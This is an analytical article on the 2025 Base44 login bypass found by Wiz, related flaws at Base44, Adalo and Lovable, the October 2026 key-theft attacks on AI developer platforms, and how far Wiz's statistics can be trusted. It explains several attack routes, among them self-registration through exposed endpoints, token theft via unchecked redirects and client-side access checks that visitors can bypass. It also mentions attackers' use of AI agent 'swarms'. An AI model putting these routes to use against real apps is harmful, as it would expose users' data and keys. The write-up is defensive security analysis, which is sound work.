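# Wiz Research, the Base44 login bypass and the security of apps built with AI

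## Wiz, Base44 and how AI app builders work

Base44 is an AI app builder. The customer describes a web app in ordinary language, an AI model writes the code, and Base44 hosts the result at an address the customer can share with colleagues or the public. Lovable and Bolt are similar services. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed that outsiders could get into private apps on Base44, and it has since used the case in broader warnings about software built this way.

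Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined "vibe coding", the usual name for the practice, in February 2025. In its disclosure of the Base44 flaw, Wiz took the term to mean trusting an AI to write code "without manual oversight". Wiz's later guide to vibe coding security also applies the term to developers who use the coding assistants GitHub Copilot or Cursor. Those developers can read the code the AI writes, but many of Base44's customers cannot, so the narrower sense fits those customers better. A finding about one group may not hold for the other.

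### Wiz, Wix and Google

Wiz and Wix are separate companies, both Israeli in origin, whose names differ by one letter. Wiz sells cloud security software, which scans the servers, databases and accounts that a business rents from cloud providers and reports the weaknesses it finds. Google completed its purchase of Wiz in 2026. Wix sells tools for building websites and has owned Base44 since June 2025, so Wiz found the flaw and Wix had to repair it. Even the trade press has confused the two names. CTech's *Wiz finds major security flaw in Base44, one month after Wix acquisition* credited Wix with independently confirming the repair, but Wiz's researchers say they did that check.

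Wix agreed to pay $80 million at first, with further payments in 2029 if Base44 met certain milestones. According to Globes' *Wix acquires Israeli vibe coding co Base44*, Base44 had opened to the public only in March 2025 and had raised no outside money. Its founder, Maor Shlomo, had six employees, all of whom had joined the month before. Çelebi (2025), in *Wix acquires AI coding startup Base44 for $80M*, put its users at 250,000. Later figures are consistent with this. In November 2025, Wix (2025) reported "over 2 million users served", which CTech's *Base44 becomes Wix’s surprise growth engine with 2 million users, $50M ARR* described as a sevenfold rise since June, the month of the sale. That implies a little under 290,000 users in June.

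Revenue has grown faster still. Base44's annual recurring revenue, meaning what current subscriptions would bring in over a year, was a few million dollars in June 2025, as CTech reported. Wix (2026) announced in March that it had reached $100 million, and on November 10, 2026 Wix put it near $250 million, according to EconoTimes' *Wix Trims 2026 Free Cash Flow Margin Outlook to Near 16%* (2026). The latest user figure, 10 million by August 2026, comes from *Base44*, a profile by Sacra, an outside business research firm. User counts presumably include people who tried the service once and left. None of these numbers measures how many apps hold anything sensitive.

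### What Wiz sells

Wiz Research is the team at Wiz that looks for weaknesses in cloud and AI products. Wiz said the team examined app builders to look for "common vulnerabilities that may impact the industry as a whole". The team reported the Base44 flaw to the two companies responsible before publishing it.

Wiz also sells products that detect the kinds of problem its researchers report. The Base44 disclosure includes a tip for Wiz customers on using a Wiz tool to find Base44 apps in their organizations, and an invitation to book a demonstration. The later guide is more plainly meant to sell. It lists many dangers, from bugs in AI-written code to prompt injection (malicious instructions in the material that an AI reads), and then presents a Wiz product that inventories a company's AI coding tools and flags the risky ones. Google, which owns Wiz, offers its own AI models and app-building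 tools, so Wiz now inspects some of its parent's competitors.

How much this matters depends on the claim. When Wiz describes a particular flaw, the company that made the product can confirm or deny it, and Wix confirmed the Base44 flaw. A figure for how common a weakness is deserves more suspicion, because it depends on whose systems Wiz examined and what it chose to count, and a seller of scanners gains from a high count. Such figures can still be accurate, and few outsiders could collect the same data, since Wiz sees inside a great many corporate cloud accounts. But a percentage from Wiz is of little use until the reader knows the sample and how Wiz defined the weakness.

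Not all the errors in Wiz's writing help it sell its products. In the guide, Wiz said that none of Base44's customers were affected. Base44's own, more careful statement, which Wiz had printed in the disclosure, said that the investigation was continuing and had "so far" found no evidence of harm to any customer. The guide therefore makes the incident look milder than anyone had established. This looks like carelessness, and it is a reason to trust Wiz's research posts over its marketing pages.

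### A personnel app, from description to hosting

An invented example shows where the different kinds of weakness can arise. Ines, who has never programmed, works in the personnel department of a company with 200 employees. She types into an app builder that she wants an app in which staff can ask for leave, managers can approve it, and the personnel department can look up everyone's salary and sick days.

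The AI designs the tables that will hold the data, perhaps one for employees (name, email address, manager, salary) and another for leave requests (who, which dates, approved or not). It also writes the pages and the code that runs when someone presses a button. Base44 customers can choose which AI model does this, according to Anthropic's *Base44 uses Claude to transform app creation from weeks to hours*. Since August 2026 Base44 has also had its own model, Base 1, which Wix (2026) introduced mainly to cut computing costs. Ines tries the result, asks for changes in plain words and tries again. She can see whether a leave request appears in the manager's list, but her screen wouldn't show whether a stranger could fetch the same list.

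The builder runs the servers, database and login pages behind each app, and sends the emails with one-time codes. All its customers share these systems. Because the same servers receive requests for thousands of apps, each request has to include an identifier showing which app it concerns. Base44's identifier is the app_id, a string of letters and digits that anyone can read in the app's web address. Knowing the app_id should not be enough to get into the app.

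That leaves the settings, which are up to Ines. The most important one decides who may use the app at all. In July 2025 Base44 offered three choices, which Wiz listed in its disclosure:

- "Public (requires login)", the default, let anyone sign up and come in.
- "Private with Beta authentication" also let people sign themselves up, so that in practice the app stayed public.
- "Private with SSO" admitted only people whom the owner had invited, and they had to log in through single sign-on (SSO), a system that lets people use one login, normally their employer's, for many services.

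The second label is misleading. Someone in Ines's position could easily have picked it because it included the word "private" and believed that she had locked the app.

### Who gets to see what

Suppose Ines chose SSO. Tom, who works in the warehouse, opens the app to ask for a week off. His browser first downloads the app's client-side code, which runs on the visitor's machine and draws the pages. Then the app has to confirm that he is Tom, which is called authentication. The builder's server sends his browser to the employer's login page. The employer's identity system checks his password, and perhaps a code on his phone, and returns a digitally signed message confirming who he is. The builder's server verifies the signature and lets him in.

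Employers like this arrangement because they can cut off access in one place. If Tom leaves the company, the IT department closes a single account and he can no longer log in to any service that depends on it. But this works only if the builder blocks everyone who tries to log in any other way. If a forgotten part of the builder's system gives accounts to anyone who asks, the employer's password rules won't keep outsiders out.

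Tom is now logged in and clicks on "My leave". The code in his browser sends a request to an endpoint, an address at which the builder's server accepts one kind of request from other software. Separate endpoints handle reading records, changing them, registering and logging in. The app's pages contact these addresses in the background, so most users never see them, but anyone with a little technical knowledge can send requests to them without opening the app.

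The server must then check whether Tom is allowed to have what he is asking for. This check is called authorization. He should get his own leave requests and salary, but not anyone else's.

An app can appear to enforce that limit without doing so. The AI may have written code that shows the "Salaries" page only to people in the personnel department. When Ines tests the app with Tom's help, the page is missing from his menu, so she is satisfied. But the code that hides the page runs in Tom's browser, where he can read, change or ignore it. If he sends a request for the employee table straight to the endpoint, and the server returns the data to any logged-in user, he receives all 200 salaries.

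The remedy is to put the limit where Tom cannot touch it. Row-level security does this with rules in the database that decide, record by record, who may read or change what. For the employee table the rule for reading might be:

`employee_email = current_user.email OR current_user.role = "personnel"`

The database checks every record against this condition before releasing it. For Tom, only his own record out of 200 passes. For Ines, all of them pass because her role satisfies the second half of the condition. Tom can't change this result by altering the code in his browser. The role needs protecting too, because if Tom can change it to "personnel" in his own user record, the rule will let him see everything.

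A row-level security rule doesn't necessarily protect data. A rule that lets every logged-in user read every record would pass an inspection that only checked whether rules existed. Such a rule works well enough for a public noticeboard, but on a salary table it would expose everyone's pay to every logged-in user.

Each check can also partly make up for a failure in the other. If a stranger gets an ordinary account on Ines's app, the rule above keeps him from seeing any employee records, because none carries his email address and he has no special role. Without the rule, he can see the whole payroll. The same login failure can therefore be nearly harmless in one app and disastrous in another.

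### Platform flaws and app flaws

The forgotten route into Tom's employer's app is a platform flaw, a weakness in the builder's own shared systems. It can affect every app hosted there, including those whose owners chose all the right settings. Ines could not have foreseen it and cannot fix it. The missing salary rule is an app flaw, a weakness in one app's code or settings. It exposes only Ines's 200 colleagues, and even flawless servers at the builder would not prevent it.

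Wiz's wider argument relies heavily on the first kind. Because all the apps run on the vendor's infrastructure, Wiz wrote, every customer "inherits the vendor's security posture", and a single fault in something as central as authentication puts them all at risk at once. This is correct, but it has little to do with AI. Businesses that use hosted email or payroll software have been in the same position for decades. AI contributes indirectly, through the speed of growth. Within months of opening, Base44 had six employees and about 250,000 users, all of whom depended on its login system. If the later figure of 10 million users is right, the same kind of flaw could now affect about 40 times as many people.

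One benefit of shared hosting is that the builder can fix a platform flaw once for all its customers, without them having to do anything. But if ten thousand apps lack a rule limiting who can see salaries, each owner may have to add one, and many won't know what such a rule is. The AI also contributes directly to app flaws, because it wrote the code and very often nobody read it.

Some weaknesses are hard to classify as either app flaws or platform flaws. For example, the owner who chose "Private with Beta authentication" got a public app. Under the definitions, that is an app flaw, since the weakness is in one app's settings and the shared systems followed that setting. But the builder wrote the misleading label. Careless defaults and an AI that regularly omits row-level rules raise the same problem, because the builder's choices produce the same hole in app after app. Calling these weaknesses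 the customers' mistakes understates the builder's responsibility, but calling them platform flaws suggests that repairing the servers would close them, when the builder may only be able to improve the apps it generates later. It is more useful to ask separately where a weakness is and who caused it.

The distinction also affects how much evidence a claim needs. If a researcher gets past a private app's login through the builder's own registration system, that one case is evidence about every app that relies on the system. But a researcher who finds one personnel app that exposes salaries would have to inspect many more apps, chosen without regard to how bad they looked, before saying anything about the rest.

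## The Base44 login bypass and its repair

Base44 had three access settings in July 2025. Two let people sign themselves up, and only the third, "Private with SSO", was meant to keep strangers out. Wiz found a flaw that let an outsider who had the link to an app with this setting create an account on it without an invitation or a stolen password.

### From a public page to a private app

Wiz's researchers began with Base44's public web pages. Two of these pages ran Swagger UI, a free tool that lists a service's endpoints, describes the input each one requires and lets the reader try them out. Many companies publish such pages for outside programmers, but Base44's also covered internal endpoints, including a group for authentication.

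One endpoint in that group registered a new user from an email address, a password and an app_id. Another confirmed the registration once the user sent back a one-time code that Base44 had emailed. Neither required proof that the person was allowed to use the app. Anyone who had ever received the app's link had its app_id, including people who had since left the company.

The researchers chose someone else's app, which admitted users only through SSO. They registered from Base44's documentation page and verified the account by entering a code sent by email, which showed only that they could read mail at the address they had given. They then logged in on the app's ordinary login page.

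Wiz's account of that last step is hard to follow. Wiz wrote that the researchers could log in "via the SSO", but an employer's identity system should reject anyone without an account there. Perhaps the login page also accepted the new password. Or perhaps the SSO button led to an identity service open to the public, and Base44 relied on its own list of accounts to keep outsiders away, even though they could add themselves to that list.

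Wiz also called the endpoints "undocumented", although its researchers found them by reading documentation. It probably meant that Base44's customer guides left them out. CTech's news report repeated the word and, a few paragraphs later, described the public documentation pages. The word makes the flaw sound better hidden than it was. Taking down the documentation would not have repaired the flaw, though, because the sign-up page of any public Base44 app presumably used the same endpoints, and visitors can see what their own browsers send.

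### The missing check

A registration endpoint has to accept people who aren't logged in, since nobody has an account before registering. Both endpoints therefore did what they should for a public app, although Wiz's emphasis on their being "exposed without authentication" suggested that Base44 should have required a login.

Base44 lacked an authorization check on whether the app allowed registration. The owner had already made that choice in the settings, but the code behind the registration endpoint did not check it. The "Salaries" page in Ines's personnel app had the same weakness on a smaller scale.

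According to Wiz, the repair made Base44 check an app's privacy settings before letting anyone register. In outline, the server now does this:

```
receive app_id, email address and password
look up the app's privacy settings
if the app does not allow registration, refuse
otherwise create the account and email the code
```

Before the repair, the server went straight from the first line to the last.

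Wix fixed the flaw quickly. Wiz reported it to both companies on July 9, 2025, the day its researchers found it, and Wix acknowledged the report that day. On July 10 the researchers retested the flaw and confirmed that outsiders could no longer register for private apps. Wix declared the issue resolved on July 13 and reported no sign that anyone had broken in. Wiz published its findings on July 29, when attackers could no longer use the details.

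Base44 has since redesigned the settings too. According to *Managing access*, Base44's current customer guide, owners choose who may enter an app separately from how people log in. They can pick "Private", "Workspace" (everyone in the owner's Base44 team) or one of two levels clearly labelled as public. A stranger who opens a link to a private app can ask to be let in. Base44 emails a code to confirm the stranger's address, and then the owner decides. In July 2025, strangers could get in without anyone's approval. Customers on the free plan, however, cannot make an app private.

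Companies can also require SSO for all their apps at once. Base44's *Enterprise SSO and app visibility* explains that Base44 then refuses any request without a signed-in user, including those that other software sends directly. These guides describe how the product should behave, but Wiz's July 10 test covered only registration for private apps.

### What an intruder could have reached

Wiz confirmed that the bypass worked on several enterprise apps. Companies used these apps as internal chatbots and knowledge bases, and to handle personnel work and personal data. Wiz warned "a couple" of its own customers, whose apps were among those exposed. It did not say how many apps it had tested or whether its researchers had opened any records.

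The total number at risk is also unknown. SecurityWeek's *Flaw in Vibe Coding Platform Base44 Exposed Private Enterprise Applications* says thousands of enterprises reportedly used Base44, but neither company said how many apps had the SSO setting. The flaw mattered only for those apps, because anyone could already sign up for the others, so Wiz's general warning that such a flaw endangers every app on a platform is too broad for this case. The flaw put the most careful customers at risk, and they probably had the most sensitive data.

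Wiz wrote that the bypass gave "full access" to private apps. It let an outsider past the login, but what they could do next depended on each app's own rules, as with Ines's payroll. Base44 now gives every app two roles by default, and the ordinary role, "user", has no special permissions. If these were already the defaults in 2025, an intruder would have entered as an ordinary user. That would have been enough to read a great deal in a chatbot that answers any employee's questions about company documents. Wiz did not report how strictly the affected apps limited what an ordinary user could see.

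### Whether anyone had used the flaw

Wiz wrote that Wix had conducted "a thorough investigation" and found no indication of past abuse. But in a statement in the same post, 16 days after Wix had declared the issue resolved, Base44 still used the words "so far" and called the investigation "ongoing". CTech also reported that a comprehensive investigation had found no abuse, and quoted Base44's statement in full.

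Both versions could be true if Wix had finished a first search and was still looking. But Base44 was describing its own investigation, so its wording deserves more weight than Wiz's summary.

Neither company said how long the endpoints had been open. Wiz gave the vulnerable period only as "July 9th and earlier". Base44 had opened to the public in March, so customers could have been exposed for about four months, or less if Base44 added the SSO setting after the launch. The companies also didn't say which logs the investigators had searched or how far back the logs went.

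This flaw would have left few of the usual signs of a break-in. An intruder would not have needed to guess a password or plant malicious software, and the records would have shown him as a new user with a confirmed email address. He could be found by comparing the accounts on each app closed to registration with that app's invitations. If Base44 had kept both lists, its engineers could have done this for all such apps at once, and a clean result would be strong evidence that nobody had got in. Neither company mentioned such a comparison, which should at least have turned up the accounts that Wiz's researchers had made.

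The repair stopped new registrations, but an account that an outsider had created on July 8 might have kept working unless Wix found and deleted it. Wiz did not say whether Wix had looked for such accounts. Wiz told customers that they didn't need to do anything, though they "may want to" check their apps' analytics for unusual visits and registrations from before the repair, and to monitor access to outside platforms more closely in general.

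Looking through the registrations mattered more for the owner of a private app than that phrasing suggests. Ines knows who works at her company, so she is better placed than Base44 to notice a stranger. Base44's dashboard now lists each user's email address, role and joining date, which she could compare with the staff list. This check would miss anyone removed more than 30 days earlier, because Base44 permanently deletes their profiles, and it wouldn't show what anyone had read.

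The evidence supports only that Base44 knew of no victims on July 29, 2025.

### Two accounts of the cause

In July 2025 Wiz called the cause a "critical misconfiguration". It concluded that the most immediate risks in AI app builders come from "fundamental security controls" rather than from dangers specific to AI, such as prompt injection. It did not suggest that AI had written the faulty code.

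By the following spring Wiz was giving a different explanation. Its *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026), published in April, described the Base44 weaknesses as "reproducible across environments due to shared generation logic". Wiz's later *State of SDLC Security 2026* (2026), a report on the security of software development, made the stronger claim that "shared generation logic introduced systemic design flaws" in Base44. Wiz had first cited the generation logic to explain why the researchers could repeat the bypass in app after app, but now cited it as the cause of the flaw.

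Wiz did not define "generation logic". In an app builder, the term would normally mean the AI model, instructions and templates that turn a customer's description into an app. If these had caused the flaw, the faulty code would probably have been inside each generated app, and Wix would have had to correct the apps. Instead, Wix changed Base44's shared system and fixed the flaw for everyone within a day. Every app used the same registration endpoint, which is enough to explain why the researchers could repeat the bypass, even if the generated code had no fault.

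In both reports, the only source Wiz linked for the new explanation was its own July 2025 post, which contains nothing about generation logic. SiliconANGLE's *Wiz finds AI has moved from tool to infrastructure* (2026) repeated the claim on April 29, but it was summarizing Wiz's report and adds no evidence. Wiz is more cautious on its web page and in its blog post about the software development report. The web page presents "shared generation logic" as a general danger, and neither the page nor the post mentions Base44.

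AI may still have had a part in the faulty code. Shlomo, Base44's founder, used AI to write 90% of his code, according to *Solo founder, $80M exit, 6 months*, the Lenny's Newsletter page for a podcast interview with him. The page also says that he had not written a single line of code in three months for the front end, the part that users see. The registration endpoint, however, belonged to the back end, the part that runs on the servers.

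Tessl's *Can AI Really Build Enterprise-Grade Software?* (2025), a summary of another interview with Shlomo in August 2025, reports that Base44 built its front end with its own app builder but used coding tools such as Cursor for the back end. It also lists user management among the services that Base44 supplied ready-made so that the AI building a customer's app would not have to put them together. Base44 had deliberately kept much of the login handling out of its app generator, so the generator is an unlikely source of this flaw.

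People may also have kept closer control of the platform than the 90% figure suggests. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about Base44, reports that the most senior engineers handled changes to several connected parts of the platform's core, because earlier Claude models could not be trusted with them. But Anthropic was promoting a newer model, and the story doesn't show who wrote the registration code in early 2025, when Base44 was much smaller.

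It is quite possible that an AI coding tool wrote the faulty endpoint and that Shlomo or a colleague accepted it. No one involved has said so in these accounts, and programmers were leaving out such checks long before AI. The code's history might settle the matter if it showed who or what wrote the endpoint and whether anyone had asked for private apps to be treated differently. Even if a tool did write it, the error would be that of a developer who trusted a coding assistant, and would not show that Base44's generator had repeated a mistake across its customers' apps.

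Wiz's July 2025 explanation is the better one unless the company publishes new evidence, because it appeared with the technical details and fits the repair. If it is right, the case is evidence of the danger of sharing one login system, but little evidence about the quality of the code that AI writes for customers. The case therefore doesn't support Wiz's estimate that one in five organizations using app builders had apps with systemic security problems, although Wiz's software development report placed Base44 directly after that estimate and called it "a similar pattern".

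The choice of explanation also affects what an app builder should do. A better model, or better instructions for it, might improve the apps that customers generate, but would not have fixed Base44's registration endpoint. A simple automatic test would have caught the flaw by trying to register a stranger for a private app and raising an alarm if the registration succeeded.

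## Other failures in shared platforms

Wiz treated the Base44 bypass as an example of a wider risk. Customers who share an app builder's systems depend on its security, so Wiz argued that a single flaw in a core component "instantly jeopardizes every single application" on the platform.

But how many apps a flaw puts at risk also depends on which part is faulty and what an attacker has to do to exploit the flaw. The bypass endangered only apps with the SSO setting. Three more sets of flaws, and a wave of real attacks in October 2026, give a better idea of how far such failures spread.

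### Earlier flaws in Base44's login

Imperva, another security company, found serious flaws in Base44 four months before Wiz did. It reported them to Base44 in March 2025, three months before Wix bought the service, but did not publish them until August. Security Boulevard reprinted Imperva's full account as *Critical Flaws in Base44 Exposed Sensitive Data and Allowed Account Takeovers*.

The worst of them let attackers steal access tokens. After a user logs in, the server gives their browser a token, a long string that the browser sends with each later request so the user doesn't have to log in again. The server treats anyone who presents the token as that user, so a thief doesn't need the password.

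One flaw was in the login page. A link to this page could include a second address, and Base44 sent users there after they logged in without checking where it led. An attacker could therefore put his own site's address in the link and send it to someone. The link opened the genuine login page, which would have looked right to a cautious user. Once the victim logged in through Google, Base44 would send the browser to the attacker's site with the token attached.

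Base44's first fix checked only that the destination started with its own address, `app.base44.com`. But `app.base44.com.example.com` also starts that way, and it belongs to whoever owns `example.com`, because the end of a domain name determines who controls it. After Imperva pointed this out, Base44 checked the whole address.

Base44 also displayed customers' apps on the same domain where users logged in and managed their accounts. Browsers stop code on one site from reading what another site has stored, but they treat pages on the same domain as a single site. Code in a stranger's app could therefore read a visitor's Base44 token. To steal a token this way, an attacker had to put malicious code into his own app and persuade someone to open it. Base44 let only paying customers edit their apps' code, but it enforced that limit in client-side code, so the attacker didn't need to pay. This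 was the same mistake as hiding the "Salaries" page in Ines's app.

In another case, when someone logged in to an app, Base44 passed that app the token for the person's main Base44 account. Suppose Ines tried out a stranger's recipe app. The stranger controlled the code that received her token, so he could have used the token to open her account, including the personnel app with everyone's salary. A token that worked only for the recipe app would have given him far less access.

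Any Base44 user could have fallen victim to these flaws, but an attacker first had to lure people to a link or an app, which is slower than Wiz's "instantly" suggests. A successful attack gave more access than Wiz's bypass, which may have let an intruder in only as an ordinary user of one app. A stolen account token opened all the victim's apps and any secret keys stored with them, and the attacker could also have added malicious code to those apps or deleted them.

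Base44 made partial repairs in March and was still changing the design of its systems in April. In July, its registration endpoint let strangers into private apps. The engineers either overlooked that endpoint while repairing the rest of the login system or wrote it afterwards. Two outside companies had found serious faults in the young service's login within five months. This is strong evidence about Base44's security in 2025, but much weaker evidence about its competitors' security.

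### The same danger without AI

Adalo is a no-code builder that lets customers build apps from ready-made parts. On July 8, 2026, the CERT Coordination Center, a US group that publishes warnings about software flaws, reported that anyone logged in to one Adalo app could retrieve the user records of any other. According to *Adalo Database API Enables Cross-App User Data Extraction* (2026), the database never checked whether the records belonged to the app that sent the request.

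Adalo's database also sent more data than the pages needed. A leaderboard might show only names, but the server could send each user's email address and other details, which anyone who looked at the browser's traffic could read. A token copied from a single visit worked from any website for about twenty days, and Adalo could not cancel it. Together, these faults let an attacker collect whole databases automatically.

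The flaw affected more than a million apps, and no setting protected them. This is much closer to what Wiz described than the Base44 bypass was. CERT traced the flaw to missing authorization checks and did not mention AI, so shared hosting alone can create the danger. One case can't show that AI adds nothing to that danger, but a customer who moved from an AI app builder to an older kind of builder would still face it.

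### Lovable's public projects

Lovable introduced a flaw while reorganizing its access rules. Its customers build apps by chatting with an AI, and Lovable stores the chat along with the code. At first it let anyone see both if the project was "public". Many customers thought "public" applied only to the finished app, so Lovable later closed the chats to outsiders. But in February 2026, Lovable "accidentally re-enabled access to chats on public projects", as it admitted in April.

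Customers tell the AI about their business, and some paste in error messages or passwords. The anonymous researcher who publicized the flaw claimed to have found names, email addresses and dates of birth in one project's chat. The researcher's screenshots appeared to confirm this, according to *Lovable denies mass data breach* (Dharampal-Hornby, 2026).

The researcher reported the problem on March 3, but it stayed open for 48 days, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. Lovable received such reports through an outside company, HackerOne, whose staff closed them because they thought the chats were meant to be visible. When the story broke, Lovable denied that it had suffered a data breach and blamed unclear documentation, then apologized later the same day.

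The researcher also accused Lovable of protecting only new projects. In the test quoted in The Stack's *Lovable spews user data*, the server refused access to a project created in April 2026 but returned the complete source code of an older one. But the newer project may have been private and the older one public, in which case the server applied their settings correctly. Lovable had made new projects private by default in December 2025, and it intentionally shows the code of public projects.

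Even so, publishing that code was sometimes dangerous. The Next Web reported that the researcher found database passwords in it, and that one affected project held the user records of a Danish nonprofit. Writing a password into an app's code is a flaw in the app, but it did more damage here because the platform let strangers read the code and because the app's owner may have misunderstood what "public" meant.

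Lovable's admission is good evidence of a platform flaw, but only in public projects. Large business customers had been unable to make new projects public since May 2025.

### The October 2026 attacks

None of these reports shows that criminals used the flaws, but criminals did break into shared platforms in October 2026. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, a post on Wiz's blog, counted at least nine companies that disclosed incidents that month, and added three more in the following days. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, named another, WorkOS, which sells login systems to software makers.

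The intruders were looking for environment variables, the settings where developers store the passwords and keys their software needs. They mainly wanted keys to AI models. Anyone with such a key can use the model at the key owner's expense or sell that access to others.

Intruders at the hosting company Zeabur read 3.2 million settings from 321,810 accounts (Löw, 2026, *Zeabur stellt Betrieb nach zwei Datenlecks ein*). They got in using Zeabur's own leaked credentials. According to Heaton (2026, *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys*), the credentials had no expiry date, and Zeabur had missed them when it replaced others after a break-in in August. Zeabur is now closing down.

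Railway, another hosting company, gave a detailed account of an attack on its platform in *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026). Railway prepared several customers' software for release on the same machine and relied on barriers to keep them separate. On October 20 an attacker used an unknown flaw to get partly through a barrier and found a credential that the machine used to reach Railway's internal systems. The credential was meant only for finishing the preparatory work, but an internal scheduling system accepted it for other requests and returned records that included customers' secrets. The attacker then copied Railway's source code and searched it for more ways in.

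Railway's engineers received an alert six and a half hours after the first break-in and removed the attacker about 26 hours after the break-in. By then he had obtained secrets from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. A flaw in a shared machine had endangered a great many customers at once, which fits Wiz's argument, but most workspaces' secrets were not taken.

Wiz followed two of the stolen keys, both owned by businesses and taken in one of the October break-ins. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, someone had tested both in a one-minute sweep through keys from several organizations. For the next few days, the thieves made only occasional requests, apparently to check that the keys still worked.

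Then, in the example that Wiz called case A, they made about 800,000 requests to AI models in thirty hours, more than seven a second. About 90% succeeded. The requests stopped when the owner dealt with the key. Wiz chose which two examples to describe, so other keys may have been used much less, but unauthorized AI use with keys stolen from Railway alone cost about $740,000, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*.

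Base44, Lovable and Bolt are not on Wiz's list. Most of the companies on it host other people's software, run AI models for them or make tools for programmers. The intruders did not all get in the same way. Fireworks AI, Lightning AI and Zeabur blamed compromised credentials, Warp suspected an outside supplier, and OpenCode blamed an old system. These causes are not evidence about the quality of an app builder's login code, let alone of the apps it generates.

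The attacks support part of Wiz's argument, because they show that attackers will work hard to break into a company that holds many customers' secrets. App builders hold such secrets too. Imperva listed secret keys among what a thief could have taken from a Base44 account, and a builder with ten million users would be an attractive target.

AI was both a tool in these attacks and the thing worth stealing. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp all reported signs of a "swarm" of AI agents, and Railway described its defense as a race between agents. Such attacks threaten any company that stores valuable keys, even if its programmers wrote all its code by hand.

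### Repairing every app at once

Wiz mentioned that a shared platform can be repaired centrally, as it was when Wix fixed the bypass in one day, but did not weigh this advantage against the danger. If each Base44 customer had run a separate copy of the login system, each would have had to update it, and someone like Ines might never have heard that she needed to.

Suppose that 1,000 companies each run their own login system, and that each system has a 5% chance of failing in a given year. About 50 companies will have a failure each year. If all 1,000 share one system with the same 5% chance, the long-run average is still 50 a year, but the failures hit every company at once, in one year out of 20 on average. Sharing by itself therefore makes failures rarer and larger.

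The average improves if the builder's engineers are better at security than its customers, which is easy when the customers can't program. It gets worse if the bigger prize attracts more attackers, as it seems to have done in October. Wiz's argument covers the size of a failure but not its likelihood, so Ines can't use it to judge whether she would be safer elsewhere, though running her own server would probably be worse.

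The advantage disappears if the builder doesn't act. CERT contacted Adalo on April 3, 2026, and still knew of no repair three months later. Adalo's customers could not fix the database themselves, so CERT advised them to keep sensitive information out of it. Central control can also spread a mistake as fast as a repair. Lovable had closed the chats of all its public projects, but one change reopened them.

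A repair also can't undo a theft. In *Security Disclosure*, Railway's first notice to its customers, Cooper (2026) urged all of them to replace every key they had stored there, because the company could not make a copied key secret again. Central repair works best when a researcher finds the flaw before a thief does, as apparently happened at Base44.

### How common platform flaws are

These cases can't be used to estimate what share of app builders have serious platform flaws. Researchers choose which services to examine, and they tend to publish when they find something. Wiz, for example, did not say in its Base44 disclosure how many app builders it had tested or how many had passed. Companies also find and fix flaws without telling anyone. The published cases may therefore make the typical builder look worse than it is, while leaving out many flaws.

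Wiz's count of nine companies in October has the same weakness, because Wiz did not say how many similar companies there are or how many the attackers had tried. To produce a useful estimate, testers would need to list app builders in advance, run the same checks on each, such as trying to register a stranger for a private app, and publish the passes along with the failures.

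## Surveys and inspections of the apps people build

App flaws should be easier to count than platform flaws, because there are millions of apps and anyone can examine a public one from outside. Researchers have inspected thousands of them. Their headline figures range from 20% to 98%, largely because they chose different apps and counted different things.

### The four flaws Wiz kept finding

In September 2025 Wiz published a study of apps made with AI app builders, along with advice it had prepared with Lovable. The study described four flaws that Wiz's researchers had found repeatedly.

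Some apps checked passwords in the browser. In one, the client-side code compared the visitor's entry with "marketingdocs2025", so anyone who opened the code could read the password. After a correct password, these apps stored a marker in the browser, such as the word "authenticated", and later checked only for that marker, so visitors could skip the login page by adding it by hand. The remedy is to have a server check the password and send the data only after the visitor has passed.

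Other apps had secret keys in their client-side code, including keys to OpenAI's models. The thieves of October 2026 broke into hosting companies for keys like these, but any visitor to these apps could copy one. Wiz advised keeping the key on a server, where a small program adds it to each request from the browser and passes the request on. That program also has to check who is calling, or strangers can still run up the owner's bill without copying the key.

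Wiz also found open databases. Many of these apps keep their data in Supabase, a hosted database service that code in the browser can query directly. The browser needs a key to do this, but Supabase designed that key to be public. It only identifies the database, and row-level security rules determine what data each visitor can access. Some sensitive tables had no rules, or rules that were far too permissive. One company's promotional or staff game, which Wiz called an "enterprise game", exposed its players' personal details and IP addresses.

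Wiz recommended starting with a rule that blocks everyone and then adding exceptions. This also makes mistakes easier to notice. If Ines forgets an exception for a table, her page stays empty and somebody complains, whereas a table open to everyone looks normal on her screen.

This weakness was already known. Palmer (2025) wrote in *Statement on CVE 2025 48757* that it was discovered in Lovable apps in March 2025. He added that Lovable later introduced a scanner, which checked only whether a table had a rule, not what the rule allowed.

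The last and simplest flaw was that people had published internal tools without any login. Wiz's researchers searched for "lovable.app" and other telltale strings and found company knowledge bases, chatbots trained on sensitive data, and mock websites filled with real records. Such apps need a login, and employers need to know that they exist.

### What "one in five" counts

Wiz reported in a headline that one in five organizations was exposed to "systemic risks" in vibe-coded apps. Underneath, it wrote that "1 in 5 organizations build on these platforms, inadvertently exposing themselves to risk", which could mean that a fifth of all organizations use app builders or that a fifth of those using them have flawed apps. Wiz gave no sample size and did not explain how it had counted.

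In 2026, Wiz's *Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of AI in the Cloud Report* used the second meaning, applying the finding to organizations that used vibe coding platforms and dating it to late 2025. But Wiz's summary page for the same report again mixes coding assistants with app builders. Wiz wrote there that 80% of organizations use AI extensions in their programming tools, then immediately referred to one in five organizations "using these platforms".

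In April 2026, while announcing new products, Wiz wrote that it had analyzed "real applications built with AI-assisted coding tools" and that 20% contained material security issues. The earlier 20% figure was for organizations. This might be a new study, but Wiz gave no date or sample size for it and the percentage is the same, so it seems more likely that someone at Wiz changed "organizations" to "applications" when rewriting the old finding.

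The share of organizations with a flawed app can be very different from the share of apps that are flawed. If 100 organizations have ten apps each, and 20 of the organizations have one flawed app each, then 20% of organizations are affected but only 2% of apps (20 out of 1,000). If instead 20% of the apps are flawed, scattered at random, the chance that all ten of an organization's apps are sound is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so about 89 of the 100 organizations would have at least one flawed app. Both of Wiz's statements could be true if most organizations had only one app, or if the flawed apps were concentrated in a few organizations, but Wiz has not suggested either.

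The figure can depend just as much on what counts as a flaw. *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026), by another security company, Symbiotic Security, covers apps that used Supabase. About half of the flaws it counted were low-severity or informational, and only 173 apps, or 16%, had a critical one.

### Moltbook

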